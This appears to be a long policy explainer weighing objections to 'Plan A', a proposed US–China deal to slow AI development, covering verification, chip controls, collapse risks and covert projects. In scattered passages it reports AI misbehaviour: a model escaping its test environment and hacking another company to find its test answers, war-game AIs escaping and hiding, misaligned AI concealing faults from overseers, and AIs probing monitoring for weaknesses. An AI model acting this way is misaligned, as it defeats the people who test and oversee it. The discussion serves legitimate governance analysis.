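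An economic model by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, which Windfall Trust summarises, implies that automating AI research need not have a large economic effect if it improves only a narrow set of abilities. So a government could see ordinary growth and unemployment figures while AI companies were approaching the danger that Plan A is meant to prevent.

However, slower growth would make the plan harder to adopt and give governments less to lose by leaving the deal. If AI had barely affected jobs by the 2028 election, voters would have less reason to demand action, and a president would have to justify the deal mainly by pointing to alarming behaviour in tests. Hashim and Mowshowitz's arguments are therefore stronger on whether governments should slow AI down than on whether they would do it through this plan.

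### Buterin's agreed triggers

Vitalik Buterin thought the two sides were arguing from incompatible forecasts. The critics called the plan naive about human cooperation and a threat to freedom, but they did not think it naive to assume that superintelligence would turn out well by default, and did not seem to worry that it could concentrate power. Buterin wrote that this attitude makes complete sense if AI is a "normal technology", whose effects resemble those of earlier inventions, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost certain by 2040.

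Buterin is unsure whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is near. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was normal, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence would come in 2030. Even then he would call the plan naive, but he thinks every alternative would be "naive squared". In the meantime, he favours measures that would help in either case, such as secure software and hardware, defences against pandemics, and secure food supplies.

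He also praised Plan A for being friendly to open source and even "mandating it". That is only partly right, because the plan keeps model weights secret.

To get past the disagreement, Buterin suggested that both sides agree in advance on a list of alarming events. If enough of them happened within a set time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or a pause. His tentative examples were super-pandemics, unemployment above 25 per cent, and something involving "slaughterbots" (small autonomous weapons). Both sides would accept the deal because the critics expect none of these events to happen and the worried side expects that they will.

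In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies that this would be great in theory, but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone should expect others to honour it. He says people have already rushed past many events they once considered obvious alarm bells.

A legislature could solve part of this problem by writing the triggers into law. The United States already has extra unemployment benefits that begin automatically when a state's unemployment rate rises far enough. But a later Congress could repeal such a law, and the law would not bind China.

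Anthropic has proposed something similar for job losses. Its framework, according to Windfall Trust, sets out different measures for unemployment of around 5 per cent, around 10 per cent, and above any historical peak. Anthropic also says it would support slowing AI development if workers lost their jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided the slowdown applied equally to all firms. No company can meet that condition alone, so the offer depends on the kind of enforcement that Mowshowitz doubts would exist.

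Buterin's example triggers could also come too late. Unemployment reflects how far AI has spread through the economy, but if companies automate AI research first, superintelligence could arrive while unemployment is still low. A better trigger would be the share of AI research done by AI. Outsiders cannot observe this well, so companies would have to disclose it. This is one reason to want more transparency from them, even for people who reject Plan A.

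### AI progress since the launch

Some evidence since July weakens the objection that AI will not become capable enough to matter. AI is now solving famous open problems in mathematics. On 9 September, Moll and Imas supported their claim that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way by linking to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Ngo can no longer count scientific breakthroughs among the things that AI has failed to produce despite high test scores.

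The mathematics is a weaker answer to Lee and to the reader who deploys AI. AI can produce a proof without customers, permits or a factory, and other mathematicians can check it without taking on legal liability. The mathematics shows that AI can do original intellectual work of a very high standard, but it is little help in predicting how soon a hospital will let AI run a ward.

Evidence on AI research is more directly relevant to Plan A, but it is mixed. Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates by itself only if the speedup outweighs the growing difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that AI had not yet reached that point, though it was getting closer. Ramez Naam, who also objects to the plan's controls, thinks diminishing returns make runaway progress unlikely.

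AI companies use their own products far more than their customers do. According to Windfall Trust, 98 per cent of OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent in the previous month, compared with 17 per cent of users at other organisations and 1 per cent of individual users. This fits Kokotajlo's complaint that the companies are automating their own jobs first. But OpenAI's staff can use the agent without limit and are probably unusually keen on AI. Heavy use also does not prove that they make discoveries faster.

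Business adoption is growing quickly too. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* reports that more than 2 million businesses use ChatGPT each week, twice as many as a year earlier. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found that the share of large American companies in the S&P 500 that had adopted AI rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 21 per cent in 2025. They found no effect on the companies' productivity or capital spending, although their data end before the advances of 2026.

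These findings support Plan A on what AI can do and its critics on how fast the economy will change. People who rejected the plan because they thought AI could not do original work no longer have that reason. The objection that growth of 50 per cent is absurd still stands, but it mainly casts doubt on the dividend and the boom, and much less on the danger inside the AI companies. The best remaining argument for waiting is that AI research still does not sustain its own acceleration. To measure this better, Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to release their staff numbers and how they divide their compute between training, experiments and serving customers.

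## Would the United States and China agree to it?

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can still doubt that the United States and China would sign a deal about it. Albergotti's "fairy tale" remark in Semafor expressed this doubt in general terms. Other critics asked specifically what each government would have to give up and whether the other would accept that.

### What each side gives and gets

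America signs because it does not dare to slow down alone. China signs partly because it is behind and, as Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten, "an enforced tie would be in their favor". America gives up its lead in algorithms by publishing its companies' research, and China accepts that America will keep somewhat more compute. Their best systems end up about equally good, but America can run more of them.

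Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that publishing the research was "a serious concession to China". He has no firm view on the exact balance of concessions, and expects negotiators to add and remove terms until both sides can accept the deal. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all the American AI companies. If he is right, America would lose less by publishing its research than it appears to, and China would gain less.

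Kokotajlo would make three arguments to an American official who puts the national interest first. The first is that people cannot control AI well now, and may control it less well once it improves itself. The second is that even if they could control it, a race could end American democracy. The president and the head of an AI company might fight over who commands an army of superintelligences, and the winner could become a dictator. The third is that countries that expect to lose everything may go to war to prevent it. Kokotajlo thinks one of these arguments may persuade people who reject the other two.

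All three are good reasons for the United States to want limits on the race. The second is a weaker reason for a deal with China, because Congress could pass laws against a power grab at home without China's agreement.

Kokotajlo was less sure about China's motives. He thinks its leaders probably do not take loss of control seriously and expect to come out ahead in the long run. As long as they hold both views, he said, they probably will not want a deal. Incidents could change the first view. In July, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. The second could change if Chinese leaders decided that America's compute would keep it ahead and that superintelligence would arrive too soon for a strategy that takes decades. When asked which government was less likely to want a deal, he leaned towards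 America, because the country in the lead is more tempted to keep going.

### When no terms suit both

A deal requires terms that both governments prefer to no deal. Negotiators call the range of such terms the zone of possible agreement. Such terms may not exist even when both governments fear the same disaster.

Suppose each government cares only about its share of the benefits of advanced AI. In this invented example, the United States expects to win 80 per cent of them in a race and China expects to win 50 per cent, so at least one is too confident. Both think the race could end in a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone, and that a deal would remove this danger. Each will sign only if the deal gives it at least what it expects from racing, which is its expected share multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

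| What the governments believe | America needs at least | China needs at least | American shares that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of disaster; America expects to win 80%, China 50% | 72% | 45% | None |
| 40% chance of disaster; America expects to win 80%, China 50% | 48% | 30% | 48% to 70% |
| 10% chance of disaster; America expects to win 80%, China 20% | 72% | 18% | 72% to 82% |

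In the first row the two demands add up to 117 per cent, so no division satisfies both. Some divisions would satisfy both in the second row, where fear of disaster is greater, and in the third, where China is more pessimistic about the race. These match the two changes of mind that Kokotajlo hopes for in Beijing. If the governments kept their original hopes of winning, some divisions would satisfy both once each government put the chance of disaster above about 23 per cent.

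Mowshowitz reports an objection in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that is harder to overcome. One commenter, Yishan, thinks China would plausibly accept equality with America in AI, but would reject any deal that made American superiority permanent. Another, Prakash, agrees and adds that America will insist on staying ahead. Unlike the demands in the table, these do not shrink as the danger grows. If China refuses any American share above half, the range in the third row disappears and the one in the second row narrows to between 48 and 50 per cent. If America also insists on a lead, no share is acceptable to both countries, however great the danger.

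Yishan suggested a "Plan A1" that would accept this and begin from equality. Mowshowitz doubts it would work. He thinks even a wise and cooperative American government would need a lot in return, especially if China asked for equality from the start, though he adds that desperate times could change this.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* also argues that the plan's terms would make agreement difficult. Beijing would like access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspections cannot solve this problem, because they show only whether a country is keeping its promises and do not give it a reason to make them.

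### What could open the range

Plan A gives negotiators some room because an American president could cite the larger stock of chips while a Chinese leader could cite equally capable models. Yishan's objection applies mainly to the chips, because the deal in the scenario locks in America's lead in compute.

The terms can also change over time. Mowshowitz notes that the scenario rebalances things such as each country's share of robots. Alexander explains why this matters. If the two economies started out equal, and America's grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would be nine times as large after ten years and America could easily crush China. The countries therefore agree to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. A modest American lead in chips in 2029 could produce a similar gap by 2040, so China would probably want to settle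 the shares for later years before it signed.

Smaller deals would require smaller concessions. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* suggests starting with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities, limited access to each other's declared civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls in return for good conduct. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors into each country's leading AI companies, most of which already monitor their own staff closely. The auditors would learn many secrets, but America would not have to publish its research to every company in the world. These inspections could support a slowdown. A hotline could not stop an intelligence explosion, though it might build the trust needed for a larger deal.

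American export controls may have made agreement harder. Kokotajlo worries most about the smuggling that follows when America bans chip sales but enforces the ban poorly. If even the Chinese government does not know where smuggled chips are, it cannot prove that it has no secret project, and a deal could fail even if both sides want it. He would either enforce the controls well or repeal them.

### Would China think it was losing?

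The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see any need for such an intrusive deal. It says America leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, but China leads in many other fields, including batteries, solar panels, electricity, electric cars and industrial robots. The author is unsure whether the American lead will last, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether Chinese leaders would recognise the danger even if it was enough.

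One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign and the United States would have more, because the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal more. But China would then be the reluctant side instead of the United States. Both governments have to want a deal at the same time, which is most likely when neither feels sure of winning or when both are frightened.

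*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Chinese leaders could understand the risks fully and still prefer weaker AI of their own to an international system that would expose sensitive research, restrict the armed forces and loosen the Communist Party's control. Mowshowitz wrote that the debate could use more Chinese perspectives. None of these writers reports what Chinese officials think of the deal, so their claims about what Beijing would accept are informed guesses.

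The forum post's other diplomatic objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban in both countries. The post's author asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and points to the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as an example of what agreements normally provide.

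The plan's author answered that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but still thought the loose arrangement much safer than no deal. The critic replied that leaders in Beijing or Washington would be accepting the definite new danger of a rival able to cripple their country's economy in order to avoid a vague one. The critic also suspects that the gap is deliberate, because any voting rule that suited one country would tend to alarm the other.

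This is a serious problem for getting the deal signed. The World Trade Organization is a less reassuring model than it looks. The United States halted its appeals body in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges, so a formal procedure also depends on powerful countries continuing to accept it.

### Canadian voters and other third parties

The deal also needs the consent of countries outside the AI race. Kyle Corbitt thought the scenario's technology was roughly plausible but its politics were naive. He could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, especially if the pitch was "we chose you since you're a soft target for the US".

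Mowshowitz does not think persuading Canada to host data centres would be one of the harder problems, provided Canada benefits enough. Kokotajlo would choose another country if Canada refused. He thinks many governments would want the role, because a host gains power over the data centres on its territory. Mongolia, for example, has almost no AI industry, but as a host it could ask to own some of the centres or to see what happens inside them. Some people told his group that the United States would never build in Mongolia. Others thought politicians would never trust the alternative of building off-switches into the chips. The group responded by proposing both foreign data centres and off-switches.

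Corbitt's objection therefore counts more against Canada as the location than against the plan. But any substitute would also have to be easy for American forces to reach, so its voters would hear much the same pitch. If the host had power over the data centres, negotiators would have to satisfy it too. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would also bargain over access to technology, exemptions or security guarantees. Kokotajlo admits that the scenario skips over how these talks would go.

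### Covid, the Second World War and war games

Mowshowitz's general answer to such doubts is that a crisis can quickly change what is politically possible, a lesson he drew from Covid. He thinks the same is true of peace treaties. Kokotajlo's more recent example is that the Trump administration condemned the licensing of AI models but then used export controls to stop Anthropic from deploying a version of Claude.

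Covid and the export controls both show that a government can quickly do things at home that it had ruled out. They are much weaker evidence about a treaty between rivals. In 2020 a country could close its schools without another country's agreement and without opening its most valuable industry to foreign inspectors. Leaders could also see Covid deaths rising day by day while they still had time to act, but Kokotajlo himself warns that a misaligned AI may hide its faults until people can no longer correct them. Plan A also has to last for eleven years, while the strictest Covid measures lasted for months.

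Kokotajlo himself compares Plan A to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than two sides signing a treaty and going home. The wartime allies did not trust each other either, and the Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project. This is a closer parallel than Covid because it involves two hostile powers. But the alliance formed only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and it fell apart soon after Germany's defeat.

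The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo said the players acting for America and China had agreed to a drastic shutdown in many of the games, though not most, and usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had escaped. Three or four games ended with a united group of countries holding most of the world's compute, while one or two small secret projects remained and a rogue AI hid on scattered laptops.

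About ten of the games started with the two countries already wanting something like Plan A. Those games went better on average, but they cannot show whether the countries would come to want it. The other games are only modest evidence, since a player can give up a national advantage without facing voters or generals.

### Ngo's objection and the turn to domestic rules

Richard Ngo questions whether rivalry with China should be the starting point. He expects domestic arguments about AI to influence each country's policy more than the rivalry does. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo also thinks the group is unintentionally reinforcing a harmful story about a race. A country that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it, so the race may have no winner.

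Mowshowitz dislikes the race framing too, but thinks most readers would have dismissed a scenario without it. He agrees with Larsen that people in Washington think in these terms. He distinguishes the present race, in which American companies push ahead at full speed and people reject safety measures by saying that China would win, from a race that the government planned and directed. He agrees with Ngo that the second kind is not happening. A commenter called Poplicola made the opposite complaint, that the scenario does not take America's hostility to China seriously enough.

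Kokotajlo moved a long way towards Ngo's position. He told Lawfare that Ngo might be right about the framing, and told 80,000 Hours that the scenario was "too DC-brained". The scenario assumes that America cannot regulate AI until China does, although much of the American public already wants strict rules whatever other countries do. He now thinks America should regulate first and then ask China to match it.

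He gave two main reasons for this order. China is more likely to believe an American president who has already restricted American companies than one who proposes a slowdown while racing. Domestic rules would also bring some protection immediately, which matters to him because he expects AI research to be fully automated before the scenario's deal begins. The drawback is that China would get part of what it wants without giving anything in return. Kokotajlo expects China to catch up only a little, because its companies make much of their progress by copying, stealing or learning from American models and so would slow down too.

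According to Timewell, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August. Kokotajlo had outlined his own first ideas to 80,000 Hours at the end of July:

- **Compute budgets:** the leading companies would use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent, instead of perhaps half, for research and training.
- **Openness and expertise:** companies would reveal more about how they train models, and the government would hire people able to evaluate them and fund the technology for checking a future deal.
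- **Legal powers:** a new law would let the government stop an intelligence explosion, with the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress able to check the president's decisions.

Kokotajlo guessed that the compute rule would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent. This fits the rule of thumb he gave Lawfare, that research with a tenth of the compute would go about a third as fast. On that basis, cutting the research share from 50 to 20 per cent would slow progress by about 35 per cent. Cutting it to 10 per cent, as he recommended to senators in September, would slow progress by a little over half. He thought the rule would be easy to enforce, because inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing. He also thought it would make AI slightly cheaper for customers.

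Starting at home would also help with another weakness in the scenario. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* complains that the scenario's president acts almost alone in reorganising an industry and binding the country for a decade. In reality, private companies own the data centres, Congress controls federal spending, courts protect property, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. A law passed by Congress would give a later deal firmer support than a president's promise.

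### The authors' odds

The authors' range of 5 to 20 per cent, reported by 80,000 Hours, is higher than the 3 to 15 per cent in Timewell's October article, perhaps because it also includes deals similar to Plan A. Timewell gave the authors' range for Plan D, the race, as 25 to 50 per cent.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more hopeful after the launch. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that the Hugging Face hack had led Kokotajlo to raise his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lower his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. The ranges that Timewell reported in October include his old estimates but not his new ones, so the ranges probably date from before he changed his mind.

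The change was mostly a loss of confidence in the race. Plan D fell by ten points and Plan A rose by only three, so the other seven must have gone to other courses of action. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the AI company employees' open letter had encouraged him, because OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He took this as a sign that the companies were turning away from Plan D.

As of December 2026, the American government still opposed strict limits on AI. President Trump had said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026), but he then told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes official Chinese policy as supporting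 international work on AI safety but insisting on national sovereignty and home-grown technology.

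## What happens if someone cheats or the deal collapses?

Even if both governments signed, one could later walk out, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan, or stay in the deal and build a more powerful AI in secret. Plan A treats both as serious risks. Tom Davidson thinks the plan would make a failure more dangerous, because both countries would go back to racing with far more chips than they had when they stopped.

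### Davidson's dry tinder

In his article for Forethought, Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then puts up huge buildings of dry tinder to study the fire safely.

Under the plan, a compute overhang starts to build up in about 2030. The extra chips add little danger while the limit on AI software holds. If the limit ends, AI systems that do AI research can use all of those chips, and the postponed intelligence explosion happens much faster than it would have in 2030.

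Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates to calculate how much faster an intelligence explosion would run. In one of the plan's supplements, the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that, which gives his hundredfold increase by 2033 and ten-thousandfold increase by 2040. The group also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would run 25 times as fast (5 × 5). By 2040 the increase would be four tenfold increases, so an explosion would run about 600 times as fast (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625).

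Kokotajlo accepted the reasoning on Lawfare's podcast, but his rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase makes research only about three times faster. The table shows both estimates applied to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Chips, compared with 2030 | Length if each tenfold increase makes it 5 times faster | Length if each makes it 3 times faster |
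|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times as many | About two weeks | About six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as many | About 14 hours | Four or five days |

The figures for 2040 are probably too extreme. A commenter on Davidson's article pointed out that some steps take time however many chips a company has. A week-long experiment, for example, still takes a week. If a tenth of the year's work is like this, the explosion would take at least five weeks, even with unlimited chips. Governments would have more than Davidson's single day to react, but the explosion would still be up to ten times faster than the one they had postponed.

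Unused software methods would also pile up. Companies under Plan A may study new methods as long as they publish them, and the Consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion, since the plan helps dozens of companies catch up. Davidson thinks this makes the pause unstable, because a government will be tempted to move first if it fears that a rival could have superintelligence within a week.

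How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction anyway, making it a hundred times faster can do little extra harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

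### Destroying the new data centres

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, acknowledges that the extra compute "could easily lead to more risk than if no slowdown had happened".

Plan A's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would return both countries to roughly the chips they had before the deal. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo called it a fail-safe and said governments could follow Plan A without it, but at greater risk. He argued that if the deal broke down, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, which could start a third world war. Off-switches would let them destroy the same chips with less fighting.

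Plan A also puts the data centres near the rival's territory, in case someone has tampered with the switches. China could easily capture American data centres in Mongolia, so America would destroy them as it left. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a greater distance would be worse because the countries would be more likely to fight over the centres, hold on to their own, or decide that destroying them was too costly.

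This is a good answer to an open collapse, in which both governments know the deal is over and neither wants the other to seize its chips. It is weaker in the case that worries Davidson, where a government cheats while claiming to comply.

The other country would have to notice the cheating quickly, since an intelligence explosion could be over within days. The cheating country could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and could copy its model weights to a safe place before anyone destroyed the chips. Davidson suggests that companies everywhere train their AIs to refuse such work, though inspectors would need AIs to find the same weaknesses to fix them.

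The switches and the locations are most useful for destroying the chips in time. But Davidson worries that the cheating country might secretly disable the switches and fly in troops to guard its data centres, so he would ban its forces from the area. A third AI power would complicate this. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within America's reach and the rest within China's, America could not stop a European intelligence explosion without China's help.

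### Would a government do it?

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each country fears retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

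China would have an extra reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. Each country keeps a protected reserve of chips, called "cold storage", in proportion to what it owned before the deal. According to Davidson, America has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent, but America has 80 per cent of the reserve and China only 8. If both countries lost everything outside the reserve, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. This gives America a reason to carry out the threat, because its lead would grow. The arrangement therefore deters China from cheating more strongly than it deters America.

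*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the problem of knowing when to act. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see them, but the only sign of a dangerous intelligence explosion might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. The author also fears that a country would destroy the data centres for some other reason. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

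Davidson tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would remove human hesitation but make ambiguous evidence more dangerous, since a false alarm could wreck the world economy. Kokotajlo's off-switches would make the destruction quicker and less violent, but a president would still have little reason to sacrifice most of the economy over a suspicion.

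### How likely is a collapse?

According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the plan's supplement on deal decline gives an international slowdown about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or getting significantly worse in its first ten years. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mentions the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The authors conclude that governments should use the time to finish the safety work within a decade or so.

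But this high chance of failure makes Davidson's objection more important. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deal has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, and a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster if it lasts. For someone who thinks the race has a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the deal is worth trying even if every collapse is fatal, because the total risk falls to about 53 per cent. Someone who puts the risk of the race at 10 per cent should want the deal only if the chance of disaster after a collapse is below 15 per cent. Davidson's faster explosion could easily push that chance above 15 per cent.

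A collapse would also leave China stronger than it is today. By then, China would have nearly caught up with America in chips, and American companies would have published their methods. Even if both sides destroyed their new data centres, China would keep what it had learned. Davidson fears that China could then win the race and that a single dictator would rule the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

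### More chips or better software?

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite policy, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, there would be no large stock of new chips to speed up the race.

Plan A adds chips because inspectors can watch them, whereas an algorithm can leak to a covert project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also says that spare chips let companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping models that reason in readable text and banning "neuralese", internal reasoning that people cannot read. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage.

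He argues for trying software first because governments could change course more easily. They could build more chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. He is right about the data centres, but software can be even harder to reverse, because nobody can take back a leaked algorithm.

Larsen took the idea seriously. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the forum version of his follow-up post, he described a variant of Plan A that mainly limits compute, and said it would be easier to enforce than the published plan. Davidson is not sure which approach is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

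### How much could a covert project hide?

A commenter on Larsen's post quoted the main estimate from the supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could probably hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving America unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is about 0.5 per cent, or the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Alexander's figure of 1.5 per cent is therefore close to the worst case. None of these figures accounts for the chance that inspectors find the project later.

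In the forum discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan wrote that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. They added that it would also struggle to get research help from the expert-level AIs sold to the public, because data centres would monitor for such use.

The two estimates of how much compute speeds up research allow a rough check on Plan A's claim that a covert project would need more than a decade. With a thirtieth of the compute, work that would take a leading company a year would take the covert project about 5 years on Kokotajlo's estimate and about 11 on the one Davidson used, so the claim holds only on the second. Kokotajlo's lower estimate makes a collapse of the deal look less dangerous but makes covert projects look more dangerous, because a shortage of chips would slow them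 less.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or comes close enough to force the other countries to respond. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted a lower figure from the plan, a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project achieves victory in the scenario. The plan concludes from this that such a project would not be worth attempting. The reader disagreed, arguing that China would gain whatever happened because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit just by signing, and a covert project would add the risk of getting caught and losing the deal.

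Larsen thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began once an intelligence explosion was well under way, because their hidden chips would have less work left to do. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over programming, and he would prefer to start even earlier.

The growing stock of chips makes the inspectors' job harder too. To rule out a hidden stock of 1.5 million chips, they would have to account for 99.5 per cent of the world's compute at the start of the deal and 99.995 per cent after a hundredfold increase. New chips come from factories that inspectors already watch, which helps, but even if only a tiny share of them went missing, they could add up to a large hidden stock.

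### Why publish the research?

Ajeya Cotra of METR had just spent months assessing the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, she explains why this work made her want Plan A's publication rule. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. It could ask whether a model used neuralese, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

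Company lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When METR could talk to more people, those people quickly raised points the group had missed. Cotra thinks open research would let scientists have that conversation from the first day and see for themselves whether a company was following the rules. Researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to report a violation.

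Kokotajlo gave Lawfare another reason. A government regulator might lack expertise, fall under a company's influence, or punish a company it disliked. If everyone could see what the companies were doing, outsiders could tell whether the regulator was treating them equally. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* records that Boaz Barak, who preferred sharing research to locking it down, also welcomed the plan as an alternative to reserving the best models for AI companies, governments and chosen partners.

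Publication has drawbacks even if nobody cheats. Cotra writes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which her organisation is trying to develop, but thinks anything less than full transparency would make AI systems harder to trust.

Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research that their competitors could copy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests large subsidies, or temporary patents that let a company release more capable models if it invents a useful safety method.

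### Would published methods help a cheat?

A commenter on Larsen's post asked what would stop a covert project from using the methods that everyone else had agreed to ban. The authors accept that such a project could learn most of what companies publish. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares full publication with two more secretive systems, one in which isolated auditors release only agreed safety information and another in which they release almost nothing.

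| System | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Total AI progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information the wider world gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Auditors release agreed information | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors release almost nothing | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The post labels the first column of figures as progress "defended", but its totals add up only if those figures are the share of progress that leaks. The total is lower because the authors expect half of all progress to come from larger training runs, whose results stay mostly inside the protected model weights.

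Whether these leaks would let a covert project make up for having fewer chips depends on how fast the published methods improve. Suppose, using invented rates, that each year new methods halve the compute needed for a given ability, and that 67 per cent of this progress leaks. A covert project with a thirtieth of a leading company's chips would make up the difference in about seven years, well before 2040. If methods improved half as fast, it would need about fifteen years, and the deal would have served its purpose by then. If auditors released only agreed information, the project would need about ten years instead of seven, but the wider world would lose more than half of the safety information.

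The small number of hidden chips therefore doesn't fully answer the objection. Plan A also needs the two governments to slow algorithmic progress, and it proposes to do this by getting most improvements from extra chips. Publishing new methods may help, because a company has less reason to invent one if its rivals can copy it at once. But Plan A expects many researchers to keep trying out of curiosity.

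A sudden discovery would be harder to deal with than steady progress. The commenter on Larsen's post estimated that 1.5 million H100 chips can do at least as many calculations a second as 1.5 million human brains. Estimates for the brain are very uncertain, but if researchers published a method nearly as efficient as the brain, a covert project might already have enough chips to run a million human-level AIs. The Consortium could ban the method within days, but the people running the covert project would already know about it from the published research.

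## Are controls on AI chips a step towards authoritarian government?

Inspectors can catch a covert project only if governments know where the world's AI chips are and what people do with them. Several critics thought this knowledge would give governments dangerous power. Some called the result an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", after the prison design in which guards can watch every cell. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan's text, answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

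### What the plan controls

Most of the rules apply only to specialised AI chips. Alexander gives the example of Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000, so an ordinary phone or laptop cannot contain one. Consumer chips are controlled only if the world starts making many more of them.

| Rule | Who must follow it | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the government and admit inspectors | Chip factories, buyers of AI chips, data centres | With the deal in 2029 |
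| Get permission before reselling AI chips | Buyers | With the deal |
| Resist cyberattacks well enough to pass inspection | Data centres | With the deal |
| Let America or China halt the chips remotely | Data centres | When the technology is ready, with cruder off-switches until then |
| Publish research and prove what code is running | Data centres that train AI | When training resumes in 2030 |
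| Stop releasing the weights of new models | AI companies | After 2030 |
| Pay for permits, or redesign chips so that they cannot train AI | Makers and buyers of phones and computers | If production heads towards twice the 2026 level |

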